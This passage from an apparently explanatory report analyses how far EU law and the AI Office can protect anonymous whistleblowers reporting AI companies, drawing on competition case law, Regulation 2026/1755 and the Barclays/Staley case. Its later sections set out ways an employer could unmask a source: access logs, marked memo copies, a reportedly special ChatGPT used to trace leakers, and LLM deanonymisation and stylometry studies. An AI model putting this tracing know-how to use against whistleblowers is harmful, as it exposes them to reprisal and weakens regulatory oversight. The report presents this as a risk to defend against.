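Mannesmann, a German producer that the Commission had fined €13.5 million, objected that it could not defend itself against an anonymous document. It said it could not check the document's authenticity or question its supplier's credibility, and that outsiders sometimes forge evidence to harm a company. It also argued that, under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, investigators may use anonymous statements as leads but not as evidence of guilt. Its more awkward point was that if nobody can verify that a third party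 supplied the document, the accused company has to trust the authority accusing it.

In *Salzgitter Mannesmann v Commission* (2007), the European Court of Justice accepted the anonymous document as evidence. It held that the human rights cases mainly concerned evidence in criminal trials, whereas this was a written document in a competition case. Competition cases depend on documents, which often contain business secrets or other information that the Commission may not freely disclose. A fair process therefore does not require the Commission to discard a document automatically because some facts about it, such as who wrote it or who handed it over, must stay secret.

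The judges considered Mannesmann's objections when they assessed how much the document could prove. The lower court had found its credibility "necessarily reduced", because the context in which it was drafted was largely unknown and the Commission's account of it could not be verified. Anonymous evidence cannot establish an infringement by itself, and it counts only where it contains specific information that matches other evidence. Here it mainly matched a statement that Verluca, a manager at the French producer Vallourec, made during an inspection in 1996. The sharing key supported parts of his statement, and the lower court gave it only secondary importance.

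This is a reasonable answer to the fear of forgery, because an invented document will usually conflict with the genuine ones. It works less well against a forger who knows the industry and can guess what the other evidence contains. The Court did not decide whether Mannesmann could rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which dates from after the fine. The Charter has had the force of a treaty since December 2009, so a company that the Commission fines today could raise the argument on a stronger legal basis.

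The judgment gives a source only limited protection. It let the Commission withhold the informant's name, but Mannesmann had seen the sharing key and had been able to comment on it. Showing Mannesmann the document was probably safe for the informant, because the document came from a meeting of several companies and was four years old when the Commission received it, so many people could have had a copy. Far fewer people would have seen the log of the twelfth test in Dublin, so the AI Office could withhold the engineer's name and still expose her by including the log in the case.

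The ruling on weight makes this harder for her. An anonymous document is useful to the extent that it contains details officials can match with something else, such as a date, a version number or the name of a test. The company can match the same details with its own records of who had access. She can reduce the risk by telling the AI Office where the company keeps the original. If officials then obtain it in an inspection, they can cite the company's copy instead of hers, as the officials in Paris had hoped to do in 1974.

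### The competition inbox and its successors

For many years the Commission relied mainly on companies to report cartels. Under its leniency programme, a company that confesses to taking part can escape its fine or have it reduced. Stephan (2017) estimated that the programme accounted for about two thirds of the cartels uncovered, and described the Commission as over-reliant on it. When every member of a cartel prefers to keep quiet, the programme does not uncover it, and an employee who knows about it may be the only person willing to talk.

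On 16 March 2017 the Commission opened an anonymous inbox for people with this kind of knowledge. An outside company runs it. According to the launch announcement in WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2017), the company passes the content of each message to officials without any metadata that could identify the sender. The sender and the officials can exchange messages, as in the AI Office's inbox. Officials do not see the sender's IP address or password, according to the European Commission's *Whistleblowers and Informants* page.

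The inbox at first covered cartels and other restrictions of competition. PYMNTS's *EU Competition Watchdog Opens Merger Whistleblower Hotline* (2023) reported that the Commission extended it in January 2023 to breaches of the merger rules and to illegal state aid. Individuals may use it, and so may companies that did not take part in the conduct they report, such as a supplier that suspects its customers of fixing prices.

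People who are willing to give their names can use an email address or a telephone line instead, and the Commission openly prefers this. It tells potential sources that giving their name and position and explaining how they know will make their statement more credible and action more likely. They can still ask it to keep their identity from everyone else. The advice fits the steel tubes judgment, in which the courts gave less weight to a document because nobody could examine its background. A named source gives officials that background, although the accused company may still not learn it. But the source then has to rely on the kind of promise of confidentiality that the Commission gave Adams.

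In April 2024 the European Commission added two inboxes for reports on large online platforms. One is for the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", the platforms that many businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page gives examples of what to report, such as a gatekeeper ranking its own services above those of its business customers or combining people's personal data without their consent. The other is for the Digital Services Act, which covers matters such as illegal content and risks to children on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. For this inbox, the Commission asks for inside information on recommender systems, advertising and risk assessments, and will not take up disputes about individual posts. Both inboxes accept anonymous reports on much the same terms as the AI Office's inbox.

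When the Commission announced these inboxes, it promised more than any inbox can deliver. According to IAPP's *European Commission establishes anonymous DSA, DMA reporting tools* (2024), it spoke of guaranteeing a whistleblower's "complete privacy" when communicating with it. In the announcement carried by IEU Monitoring (2024), it invited people to report "without fear of reprisal". Encryption does not affect what the recipients do with a message or what the platform can infer.

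According to ProMarket, many small businesses fear that a platform will exclude them or lower their ranking if they complain openly. A seller can leave its name off the form, but the platform will easily be able to identify it if the evidence is a fall in the seller's own sales after a dispute with the platform.

The Commission's pages on the three inboxes don't give the number of messages received or the share that lead to an investigation. But the Commission has credited the competition inbox with a part in its case against the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which it fined €329 million in June 2025. In a cartel that ran from July 2018 to July 2022, the companies agreed not to poach each other's staff, exchanged sensitive business information and divided up national markets. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo at the time, and the shareholders' agreement contained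 the first no-hire clauses.

According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*, information from a national competition authority and from the anonymous inbox prompted the Commission to monitor the market. It carried out surprise inspections in June 2022 and November 2023, and opened formal proceedings in July 2024. Both companies then admitted their part and settled, in exchange for a 10% reduction in their fines.

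This is close to ideal for an anonymous source. Officials learned from the tip where to look, and the inspections let them collect evidence from the companies' own files. Since both companies admitted the cartel, the Commission did not have to defend the credibility of an unnamed informant. The press release does not show how much the tip added to what the national authority had supplied, or whether the sender stayed anonymous. At least three years passed between the tip and the fine.

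Delivery Hero and Glovo also learned from the press release that someone had used the inbox. This may have been harmless, because the source could have been an employee, a former employee, a restaurant or a competitor. The AI Office should ask the source before describing a success to advertise its own inbox, because far fewer people may know about something like a missing test.

### What a source can rely on today

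A source who writes to the Commission today has a firmer legal position than Adams had in 1973, largely because he won his case. The Commission can no longer argue that its duty of secrecy protects only companies or that it ends when the source changes jobs. But the duty depends on the source's request, and the Court held Adams's silence about the papers against him. The engineer should therefore ask in her first message for her identity to be kept secret. She should also say which parts of the log could identify her, and ask the AI Office to consult her before it shows the log, or an edited version, to anyone outside. The Commission would then find it much harder to argue that she is half to blame.

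She can do so without giving her name. The Court did not have to consider a source whom the officials could not identify, but its reasoning should cover such a source too, because officials can expose her by passing on her document even if they don't know who sent it.

The secure inbox also changes what each side can be expected to do. In 1974 the officials excused themselves by saying they had no address for Adams. An official with access to a secure inbox can leave a warning within minutes, so that excuse would no longer hold. But the engineer has to log in to read the warning. If she throws away the password after sending her report, a court might treat her as it treated Adams, who went back to Switzerland without asking whether it was safe. She would do well to check the inbox regularly, and always before she travels to a country where the company could have her prosecuted.

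It is less clear whether an authority must warn a source when the warning would hamper an investigation. The confidentiality standard the AI Office adopted lets an authority disclose a source's identity without notice in that situation. In Adams's case, nobody argued that a warning would have harmed the investigation of Roche, so the Court had nothing to weigh against his safety. A voluntary policy cannot override a duty the Court laid down, but a future court could decide that the duty has limits.

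A ruling against the Commission cannot protect a source from the courts of another country. The competition department now tells employees that the Whistleblower Directive protects them "in the EU". Adams worked in Basel, and the Directive would not bind a Swiss court today, just as Community competition law did not in 1976. Before sending anything, someone who works for an AI company outside the EU should find out whether local law treats a report to Brussels as a crime.

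The Commission's conduct in the Adams case was more mixed than the outcome suggests. Its officials tried other ways to get the papers before they used Adams's copies, and Schlieder turned down an offer that would have made their work easier. But the officials testified that nobody had told them how to handle the papers, and that nobody thought of warning Adams. Written procedures are the obvious remedy for such failures, and the AI Office says it has them. The Commission later paid Adams's bail and his lawyers, but then contested his claim for damages on almost every point. The judgment came eleven years after the officials handed over the photocopies.

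The Commission has since kept the steel tubes informant's name secret through two rounds of litigation. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders might not hear about it if the Commission exposed a source. Adams learned of Alder's visit, which was central to his case, only from the Commission's written defence. The Commission argued that he had sued too late, because claims against it expire after five years. The Court let him proceed only because he could not have known of the visit earlier.

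## What an accused AI company may see

Before the AI Office can fine the engineer's employer, it has to let the company see and answer the evidence. In 1979, when Roche appealed against its vitamin fine, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not use a document against a company if withholding it hampers the company's defence. The Commission therefore often cannot build a case on a source's document while keeping it secret.

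The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the details for providers of general-purpose models. It covers model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, and it never mentions whistleblowers. It seems to have been written for companies that submit their own documents, and several of its articles are hard to apply to an engineer who submits her employer's.

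### Two groups of readers

The company has no access to the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. After that, Article 8 gives two groups of people access to different material.

People inside the company get every document that the findings mention, after the Commission has blacked out business secrets and other confidential information. The company can also hire outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names it gives the Commission in advance. They may read every document on the file with nothing blacked out, including those the findings do not mention. In return, they accept terms that forbid them to share anything with people who have not signed, including their client. The Commission can send them the documents or make them come to its offices to read them. In cartel cases, it similarly lets accused companies consult oral confessions only on its premises.

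If the engineer's report is on the file, a few outside advisers paid by her employer will by default read all of it, including her name if she signed it. Most of them will keep quiet, since a lawyer who leaked could lose the right to practise. The technical experts are a greater risk. Few people know how to test whether a language model helps with hacking, and an expert from that small field may know her team and recognise its work. The expert may also take a job with the company later, which the regulation does not forbid. An adviser who does so during the investigation or in the three years afterwards must tell the Commission, confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, and promise to stay silent, but they will still remember who wrote the report. The regulation sets no penalty of its own for an adviser who breaks the terms.

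In exceptional circumstances the Commission may withhold a document from the advisers too, or black out part of it, if it finds that the likely harm to whoever submitted the document outweighs the document's importance for the defence. This exception is narrow because the only harm that counts is harm from showing the document to advisers who are bound to secrecy. The engineer therefore has to explain how her name could get from a law firm to her manager, not just say that her employer would dismiss her. One fair explanation is that the field is small and experts change jobs. The Commission should usually be able to black out her name, because it seldom matters to a defence about whether the company left out a test and why. It would find it much harder to withhold the whole report if the report contains anything that helps the company, such as a remark that the test may have had a fault.

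The Commission may also give out redacted documents instead of full ones, including to the advisers, to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden. Protecting a source is not one of those reasons. The Commission could probably still cite delay or burden when a file has thousands of documents, but it would struggle to do so in a small case about one missing test.

Article 8 also lets the company use the documents only in the proceedings themselves or in related cases under the AI Act. Roche's lawyer used the Commission's photocopies in the criminal complaint that led to Adams's arrest, and a company that did this with documents from an AI Act file would break the rule. But the rule applies only to documents that the company obtained through access to the file. Commission officials gave Roche the photocopies during the investigation, long before that stage, so Article 8 would not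 have covered them.

### What a source agrees to

Article 9 forbids the Commission to disclose anyone's business secrets or "other confidential information", except as Article 8 or the AI Act allows. Under its second paragraph, people who voluntarily supply documents, including through the inbox, "agree" that the Commission may grant access to those documents under Article 8. The Commission must inform them of this but does not have to ask for their consent.

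The AI Office has promised to share identifying information only with the reporter's consent. A company's lawyers could argue that the engineer consented when she pressed the upload button, but this argument is weak because the confidentiality standard that the AI Office adopted requires explicit consent, and consent implied from an upload is not explicit. The paragraph also refers to access under Article 8, which includes redactions and an exception for harm. On the better reading, she accepts these rules on access but does not give anyone permission to disclose her name. The AI Office could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the tool's page.

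Another problem is the paragraph's reference to the "originators" of documents. When an employee sends in a company's test log, it is unclear whether the originator is the employee who supplied it or the company that produced it. If officials treated the company as the originator and asked it to mark the business secrets in the log, they would alert it to the leak.

The Commission may ask an originator to mark what is confidential, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what was removed. If the originator does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. An engineer who sent her report and never logged in again would not see the request, and the Commission could then treat her report as non-confidential.

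If she does claim confidentiality and the Commission disagrees, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it has to tell her and give her one week to object. If she objects, it can still adopt a reasoned decision to disclose, which takes effect at least a week after it notifies her. She could use that week to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision. She would need a lawyer and would have to give the court her name, though she could ask the judges to leave it out of public documents. A source who opens the inbox once a month could miss the whole procedure. Only someone who has claimed confidentiality has the right to object, which is another reason to claim it in the first message.

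The accused company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, a week more than in the March 2026 draft that CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes. Article 13 also allows "the provider concerned" to ask for a deadline extension, but doesn't mention anyone else.

Article 14 requires documents sent digitally to the Commission to carry a qualified electronic signature, which a person can get only after a certified company has checked their identity. The certificate can show a pseudonym, but the company that issued it still knows who the person is. If this requirement applied to the whistleblower tool, nobody could report on a model provider anonymously.

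The signature rule probably does not apply to a first report. The regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine, and a first report normally comes before either. The Commission had also been running the inbox for eight months when it adopted the regulation, and is very unlikely to have meant the rule to close it. The position is less clear for a document that the engineer sends after proceedings have opened, because the text makes no exception for her. A company might then argue that the Commission never properly received the document. A court would be unlikely to exclude evidence on this ground, because the rule serves to establish who sent a document and when, and the company could challenge its authenticity directly. Signing as a precaution would be a mistake in either case.

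### Whether a name is "confidential information"

The Commission's notice on access to the file (Official Journal of the European Union, 2005) lets companies accused in competition cases see everything on the file except internal documents, other companies' business secrets and other confidential information. This last category includes any information that would let a company identify complainants or other people who have a justified wish to stay anonymous, such as informants who fear reprisals.

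The notice relies on a case involving two companies that dominated the British plasterboard market, British Gypsum and its parent, BPB Industries. The Commission refused to show them certain letters from third parties, and in 1995 the Court of Justice upheld the refusal. It reasoned that a dominant company might retaliate against customers, suppliers or competitors who had helped the Commission, and that they will come forward only if they know the Commission will take account of their request for confidentiality.

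The AI regulation uses the same phrase, "other confidential information", but does not explain it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, noticed this gap in the draft. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) proposed a clause that would treat a complainant's identity like a business secret, so that the Commission could disclose it only by a reasoned decision that weighed the interests at stake. The institute was mainly concerned about small companies that build on someone else's model, whose supplier could raise their prices, degrade their access or cut them off. It conceded that full anonymity might not last throughout the proceedings. The adopted text has no such clause.

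A company's lawyers could say that the Commission considered the idea and rejected it, though the Commission may equally have thought the clause unnecessary. EU courts have applied the competition rules on file access to customs cases but refused to apply them to anti-fraud investigations and state aid reviews, so the engineer can't be certain that the plasterboard ruling covers her. Still, AI Act proceedings look a lot like competition cases, with written accusations, a right to reply and a fine at the end. An employer can also do more harm to one employee than British Gypsum could do to most of its customers. And the treaty duty of secrecy that decided the Adams case ranks above any regulation, so a court has to interpret Article 9 consistently with it. The engineer has a good argument that her identity is confidential information, but a model provider can contest it until a court rules.

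### Whether the tip joins the file

The engineer wrote in October 2026, before the Commission had opened proceedings against her employer. Article 9 protects information that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" against a provider, and a tip that arrived months earlier does not obviously fit those words. The Swedish version, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), refers to information obtained *in order to open* proceedings, which fairly describes a tip. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and where they differ, the courts look at the rule's purpose. Article 9 is meant to protect confidential information, and it would do that badly if it excluded the report that started the case.

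The same reasoning makes it more likely that the tip is in the file, a term the regulation does not define. In competition cases the file holds everything that the department obtained, produced or assembled during its investigation, and an investigation usually starts well before formal proceedings. The EU courts have also held that the Commission may not decide alone which documents are useless to the defence. If the AI Office left out the engineer's report and the company later learned of it, the company could use the omission to challenge the fine, so she should assume that her report will be in the file.

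Article 8(5) probably does not exclude her report or messages from access. It excludes "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents of the Commission" and of various other authorities. Her report is confidential and her messages are correspondence, but the words "of the Commission" probably apply to all three items, so that the exclusion covers only the authorities' own papers. If it covered everyone's confidential information, the outside advisers' right to read unredacted documents would be worth very little. The matching rule for AI systems supports the narrower reading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d*, which reproduces the amended Act, the correspondence in question is between the AI Office and other authorities.

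On this reading, an official's memo summing up the tip is internal, so the company cannot see it. The tip itself came from outside, so the company can still see it, subject to redaction and the exception for harm. If the three officials who receive reports write a short memo on what to look for and their colleagues work from that, fewer papers in the whistleblower's own words will circulate, although the original will still exist.

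The paragraph ends with a reservation that nothing in it prevents the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". This puts the engineer at a disadvantage, because the more a case depends on her evidence, the easier it becomes for the Commission to disclose it. But the clause permits disclosure and does not require it. It also affects only the exclusions in its own paragraph, so the redactions under Article 9 and the exception for harm still apply. The clause covers only necessary information, and officials rarely need to know or show who sent a test log to prove that a company left the test out of its documentation. They do not need her copy of the log either, if they can get another one.

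### Two copies of one test report

If the AI Office reads the engineer's log of the twelfth test and then asks her employer for all its reports on cybersecurity tests of the model, the request need not look suspicious. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The employer has even less reason to suspect a tip if the AI Office sends the same question to several providers.

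The company sends forty reports, including the log of the twelfth test, and the preliminary findings cite this copy. When the company's staff read the evidence, they see the copy they supplied, without the engineer's username in the file properties or her covering message. Because the copy came from the company, nobody has to vouch for its authenticity.

Her own upload is probably still on the file, where the outside advisers could ask to read it. The company's copy helps her here too, because the Commission has to weigh the harm to her against the importance of her document for the defence, and a second copy of a report the company already has is of little importance. Her covering message may matter more to the defence, particularly if it explains why the team dropped the test.

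The method fails if the company sends only thirty-nine reports and withholds the one the engineer copied. An incomplete or misleading answer is itself punishable under the AI Act, but the engineer's copy may be the only proof that the answer was incomplete, which would make it strictly necessary to prove an infringement. Officials may not be able to search for the original, because their power to inspect premises comes with the supervision of AI systems, while the duty to document tests concerns the model. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the results of evaluations.

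The AI Office's one good way to check is to demand access to the model, up to the level that the company's own employees have, and repeat the test. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the experts do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The company would then know that an evaluation was taking place but not which test the experts were running. A matching result would corroborate the engineer's log, as the steel tubes ruling requires for anonymous evidence, but it would not prove that the company had known of the danger.

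To prove the charge about the documentation, the AI Office might have to cite her copy. Redaction would protect her poorly, because the company would recognise its own test from a single line. The officials could ask her whether she accepts the risk, look for another witness, or drop that charge and pursue only the danger. Dropping it would be frustrating, but the Commission has no duty to pursue every breach.

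Differences between the copies can also cause trouble. If the company's version ends with a paragraph declaring the test invalid and the engineer's version does not, someone may have added the paragraph after the AI Office's request, or the engineer may have uploaded an early draft. The company would then have a strong claim to see her version, and the advantage of the second copy would be gone. She can reduce this risk by telling the AI Office which version she sent and whether she knows of others.

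### The draft rules for AI systems

Regulation 2026/1755 applies only to cases against model providers. An insider who reports on a chatbot or on a large platform's ranking system comes under Articles 75c and 75d, which the July 2026 amendments added to the AI Act. Article 75d gives the accused company access to the file on negotiated terms, or on terms set by the AI Office if the parties cannot agree. Access is subject to the interest of the company or any "other person concerned" in protecting business secrets. This gives little protection to an engineer, who has no business secrets of her own. The clause on information necessary to prove an infringement is in the same paragraph as these safeguards, so it can override more of them than in model cases.

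On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation that fills in the details. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a nine-article text that would give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the regulation before the end of the year, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

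The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards for access to the file. It asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. The Commission did not act on the institute's similar request in the spring, but it can still act on this one. A clause treating a source's identity as confidential would bind the Commission only in cases about AI systems, but the Commission would then find it hard to justify giving sources less protection in cases about AI models.

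### Other ways to ask for a name

Only the accused company has a right of access to the file. Other people can ask the Commission for information under different laws, and they do not have to wait for preliminary findings.

Suppose the engineer wrote that the head of testing told the team at a Thursday meeting to drop the test. That sentence is the head of testing's personal data. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the data-protection law for EU institutions, the head of testing can ask the Commission what personal data it holds about them and request any available information about where it came from. The Commission is also supposed to tell them that it has the data, normally within a month, without waiting for a request.

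Without exceptions, these duties would make the inbox useless. The Commission need not notify the manager if doing so would seriously impair the purpose for which it holds the data, or if professional secrecy covers the data. Giving the manager a copy of the data must not harm the rights of others. The Commission can also restrict the right of access through internal rules, and can withhold its reasons if giving them would defeat the restriction. The EDPS advises institutions to remove details about whistleblowers from anything they release to the accused, unless the whistleblower consents, criminal proceedings require the details or the report was maliciously false. Deleting the engineer's name would not be enough, because only the people at the Thursday meeting could have reported what the manager said.

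Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 lets anyone who lives in the EU, or any company with its registered office there, request Commission documents without giving a reason. *Kroes maakt procedure antitrustzaken transparanter*, the Commission's announcement of the 2005 notice, points out that this right is separate from access to the file and has a different purpose. A journalist could request the engineer's report, and so could a law firm that does not name its client.

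The Commission can refuse access to protect an investigation, commercial interests or someone's privacy. In *Bavarian Lager v Commission*, one of the 2010 judgments in Statewatch's *Case law summary*, a beer importer wanted the names of everyone who had attended a meeting with Commission officials. The Commission released the minutes but blanked out five names, because two people had objected and it could not reach the other three. The Court of Justice upheld the decision to withhold the names because the importer had not shown why it needed them.

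In competition cases the Commission may presume that the whole investigation file is confidential, without examining each document. The AI Office will probably claim the same presumption. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that such presumptions force applicants to produce evidence about documents they cannot see. This objection is serious when the public wants to know how the Commission treats large technology companies. But a blanket refusal is safer for a source than a reasoned one, because even a list of the documents on file could reveal that one came from inside the company. If the courts rejected the presumption for AI cases, the privacy exception would still protect the source's name, but the Commission would have to find every other detail that could identify the source.

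Courts can overrule the Commission's decision to keep a document secret. If the company challenges its fine, the General Court can order the Commission to produce the engineer's report. The judges can read it before deciding whether the company needs to see the report itself or only a summary. A national court has less power because the EU's archives are inviolable, but the Commission cannot ignore its request. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Court of Justice told the Commission to give a Dutch judge its inspection reports on suspected fishing fraud unless it could show compelling reasons to refuse. An Irish judge in a criminal case about stolen trade secrets could make a similar request. The Commission would have a strong reason to resist, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

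### What the AI Office can promise

The AI Office can promise without qualification that it will not ask for the engineer's name. If she never gives it and nothing in her files reveals it, no adviser, manager, journalist or judge can get it from the AI Office. The AI Office can also promise that the company will have no access to the file before the preliminary findings, because Article 8 forbids it. And it can promise to look for the evidence elsewhere before relying on her copy, since that is its own decision. It does not appear to have promised never to cite her copy without her consent. It could do so, but some breaches would then go unpunished.

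If the Commission knows a whistleblower's name, its promise to keep the name from her employer should hold as long as she has claimed confidentiality, the company can defend itself without knowing who she is, and no court orders otherwise. The same conditions apply to keeping her report from the company's outside advisers, but the Commission must also find the circumstances exceptional. A promise to consult her before any disclosure is useful, but the needs of the investigation may override it.

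The AI Office cannot promise a whistleblower that nobody who works for the company will ever read what she wrote, or that the company won't work out who wrote it.

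## How an anonymous author can be traced

On 21 June 2016, a board member of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior executive. The author signed as "John Q. Public", claimed to represent a long-term shareholder, and criticised the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, in the hiring. Three days later, a letter with similar concerns reached the bank's New York office. Its authors wrote that they worked for Barclays.

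Staley thought the allegations were malicious and came from someone at a former employer. According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial conduct regulator, he told the bank's security department on 28 June to find out who had written the first letter. Senior colleagues advised him the next day not to try, and the department stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Without checking, he told the security department on 11 July that he had clearance to resume.

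A Barclays employee in the United States then took the matter to outside contacts, and by 27 July they had supplied the date, time, place and price of the postage. Security staff tried but failed to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August they told Staley that they could not identify the author, and he asked whether they could at least send the author a reply.

The New York State Department of Financial Services took a harsher view. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarises its findings. One of the outside contacts was a postal inspector, whose agency investigates crimes. To get his help, the bank's side described the letter as "a threat to the bank" that involved "potential criminal activity", although it was about a hiring decision. Three days before Staley resumed the search, the head of the whistleblowing team had urged him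 not to look for the writers. The FCA found that Staley pursued only the writer of the first letter, whereas the New York regulator found that he pursued the writers of both, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

The FCA fined Staley £321,200 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him another £321,230 in its *Final Notice* (2018). Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The two fines and the bonus cut came to about a quarter of his yearly income as calculated by the FCA. New York fined the bank $15 million. According to the Bank of England, Barclays also had to tell the British regulators every year until the end of 2020 about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

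Staley had relied on the bank's policy protecting only employees. The whistleblowing team did not distinguish between employees and others when it investigated, partly because it could not tell whether an anonymous author worked for the bank. The FCA noted that British rules have protected "any person" who reports since 7 September 2016, which was a month after Staley gave up trying to identify the author.

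The bank's search failed because the best evidence was at a post office, and the bank had to ask outsiders for it. An AI company trying to find out who wrote to the AI Office would already have most of the evidence.

### From 4,000 employees to four

Leaving out a name does little to protect an author whose report contains facts that few people know. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, illustrate this with an invented employee who reports that her boss poured a toxin into a sink. If she writes that it happened "after our group meeting", she must be one of the five people in the group. If she was the only one who stayed behind, the same phrase identifies her. Deleting the boss's name would not help her, because the company's records show who leads the group.

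The same thing can happen to the engineer in Dublin. Suppose her company has 4,000 employees and learns the following facts about the report one at a time. The numbers are made up.

| What the company learns about the author | Whom this fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the company | All staff | 4,000 |
| Knows how it tests models for misuse | Safety and security testers, and their managers | 160 |
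| Knows about a test on a power company's network | The cybersecurity testers among them | 40 |
| Has the log of the twelfth test | Those who opened the log | 16 |
| Has also seen the documentation sent to Brussels | Those who opened both files | 4 |

Together, the steps cut the group a thousandfold, though none cuts it by more than a factor of 25. Personal details combine in the same way. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

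The engineer could have avoided the last step. Along with the log, she uploaded the company's list of eleven tests, which the company had already sent to the AI Office. If she had uploaded only the log and asked the officials to check whether their file mentioned it, nothing in her report would have shown that she had seen the documentation, and the company would have had sixteen suspects instead of four.

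Four suspects are rarely equally likely to be the author. According to the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, more than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally. If one of the four argued in a meeting that the test belonged in the file, her manager will hardly consider the other three. An employer also doesn't need to be certain who the author is, since, as Staufer and colleagues point out, it could dismiss a whole department of five.

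### The evidence an employer already has

The last two rows of the table depend on access logs, which record who opened which file and when. Most large companies keep them, and a leading AI company has good reason to keep thorough ones because it has to guard its models against theft. If an engineer opened a test log in October for the first time since the spring, and the AI Office asked about that kind of test in November, someone checking the access logs may connect the two.

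A company can also mark the copies of a sensitive memo before circulating it, by changing a comma, a synonym or the last digit of a figure in each recipient's version. Anyone who quotes the memo exactly or shows a picture of it then reveals whose copy it was. Deleting the author's name from the file properties does not remove the mark, which is in the text. The properties are a separate risk, as are comments and earlier versions saved in the document. A screenshot may show the time, the open tabs or the account name.

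An office network can record an employee's visits to the inbox, and work laptops often log which files she copies to a memory stick. A log of copied files can connect her to the report even if the report contains no clue to who wrote it.

Until recently, going through all this material took a team of investigators, but OpenAI may have found a quicker way. In early 2026 the technology newspaper The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of news leaks. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives the model a published article, and the model can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It then suggests which files or channels contained the information and who had access to them.

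It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and a single anonymous source is weak evidence. The report also concerns leaks to journalists, not disclosures to a regulator. But the method would work on any text. A company does not normally see what a whistleblower submits, but it sees the AI Office's questions and, if the case goes far enough, the Office's preliminary findings and part of the file. It could give any of these to a model and ask which employees knew enough to have supplied the information behind them.

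Staley needed a security department, an analyst and a postal inspector to search for the author, and several colleagues who heard about the search told him or his staff to stop. A manager who can ask an AI model to identify an author may not have to tell anyone.

### How well language models identify authors

Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can identify the person behind an anonymous online profile. They took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts, and removed names, handles and links. They gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

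People who link their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most. A second test, closer to a whistleblower's situation, used interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, named the wrong person for two and gave no answer for the rest. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be sure of all of them.

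The agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed. The main change is that such an investigation now costs less. An employer's task is also easier than the agent's, because it searches a staff list of a few thousand people rather than the whole internet.

Models are much less accurate at identifying an author when the candidates resemble one another. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors from the same field. The better model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty researchers, who judged five papers each, were right only 11% of the time. This worse-than-chance result probably reflects the small sample more than human ability.

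Gloire and Mitra then chose candidates whose work overlapped more closely. The model's shortlist now averaged 2.8 names out of five and included the right author 51% of the time. Choosing the same number of names at random would have included the author 56% of the time, so by this measure the model did no better than chance. Both models in the study are a couple of generations old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the four colleagues who opened both files in Dublin are more alike than any five scientists in the study. The report's subject can identify their team but not which of them wrote it.

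Writing style might identify the author of an anonymous report. An employer that obtains the report's wording can compare it with years of each suspect's messages. One suspect may always write "w.r.t." or put two spaces after a full stop, for example. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that combines measurements of style with a language model's reasoning, and reports high accuracy in identifying who wrote news articles. The agent also explains its conclusions, so a company could use it to produce what looks like evidence against a suspect.

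### Rewriting a report to hide its author

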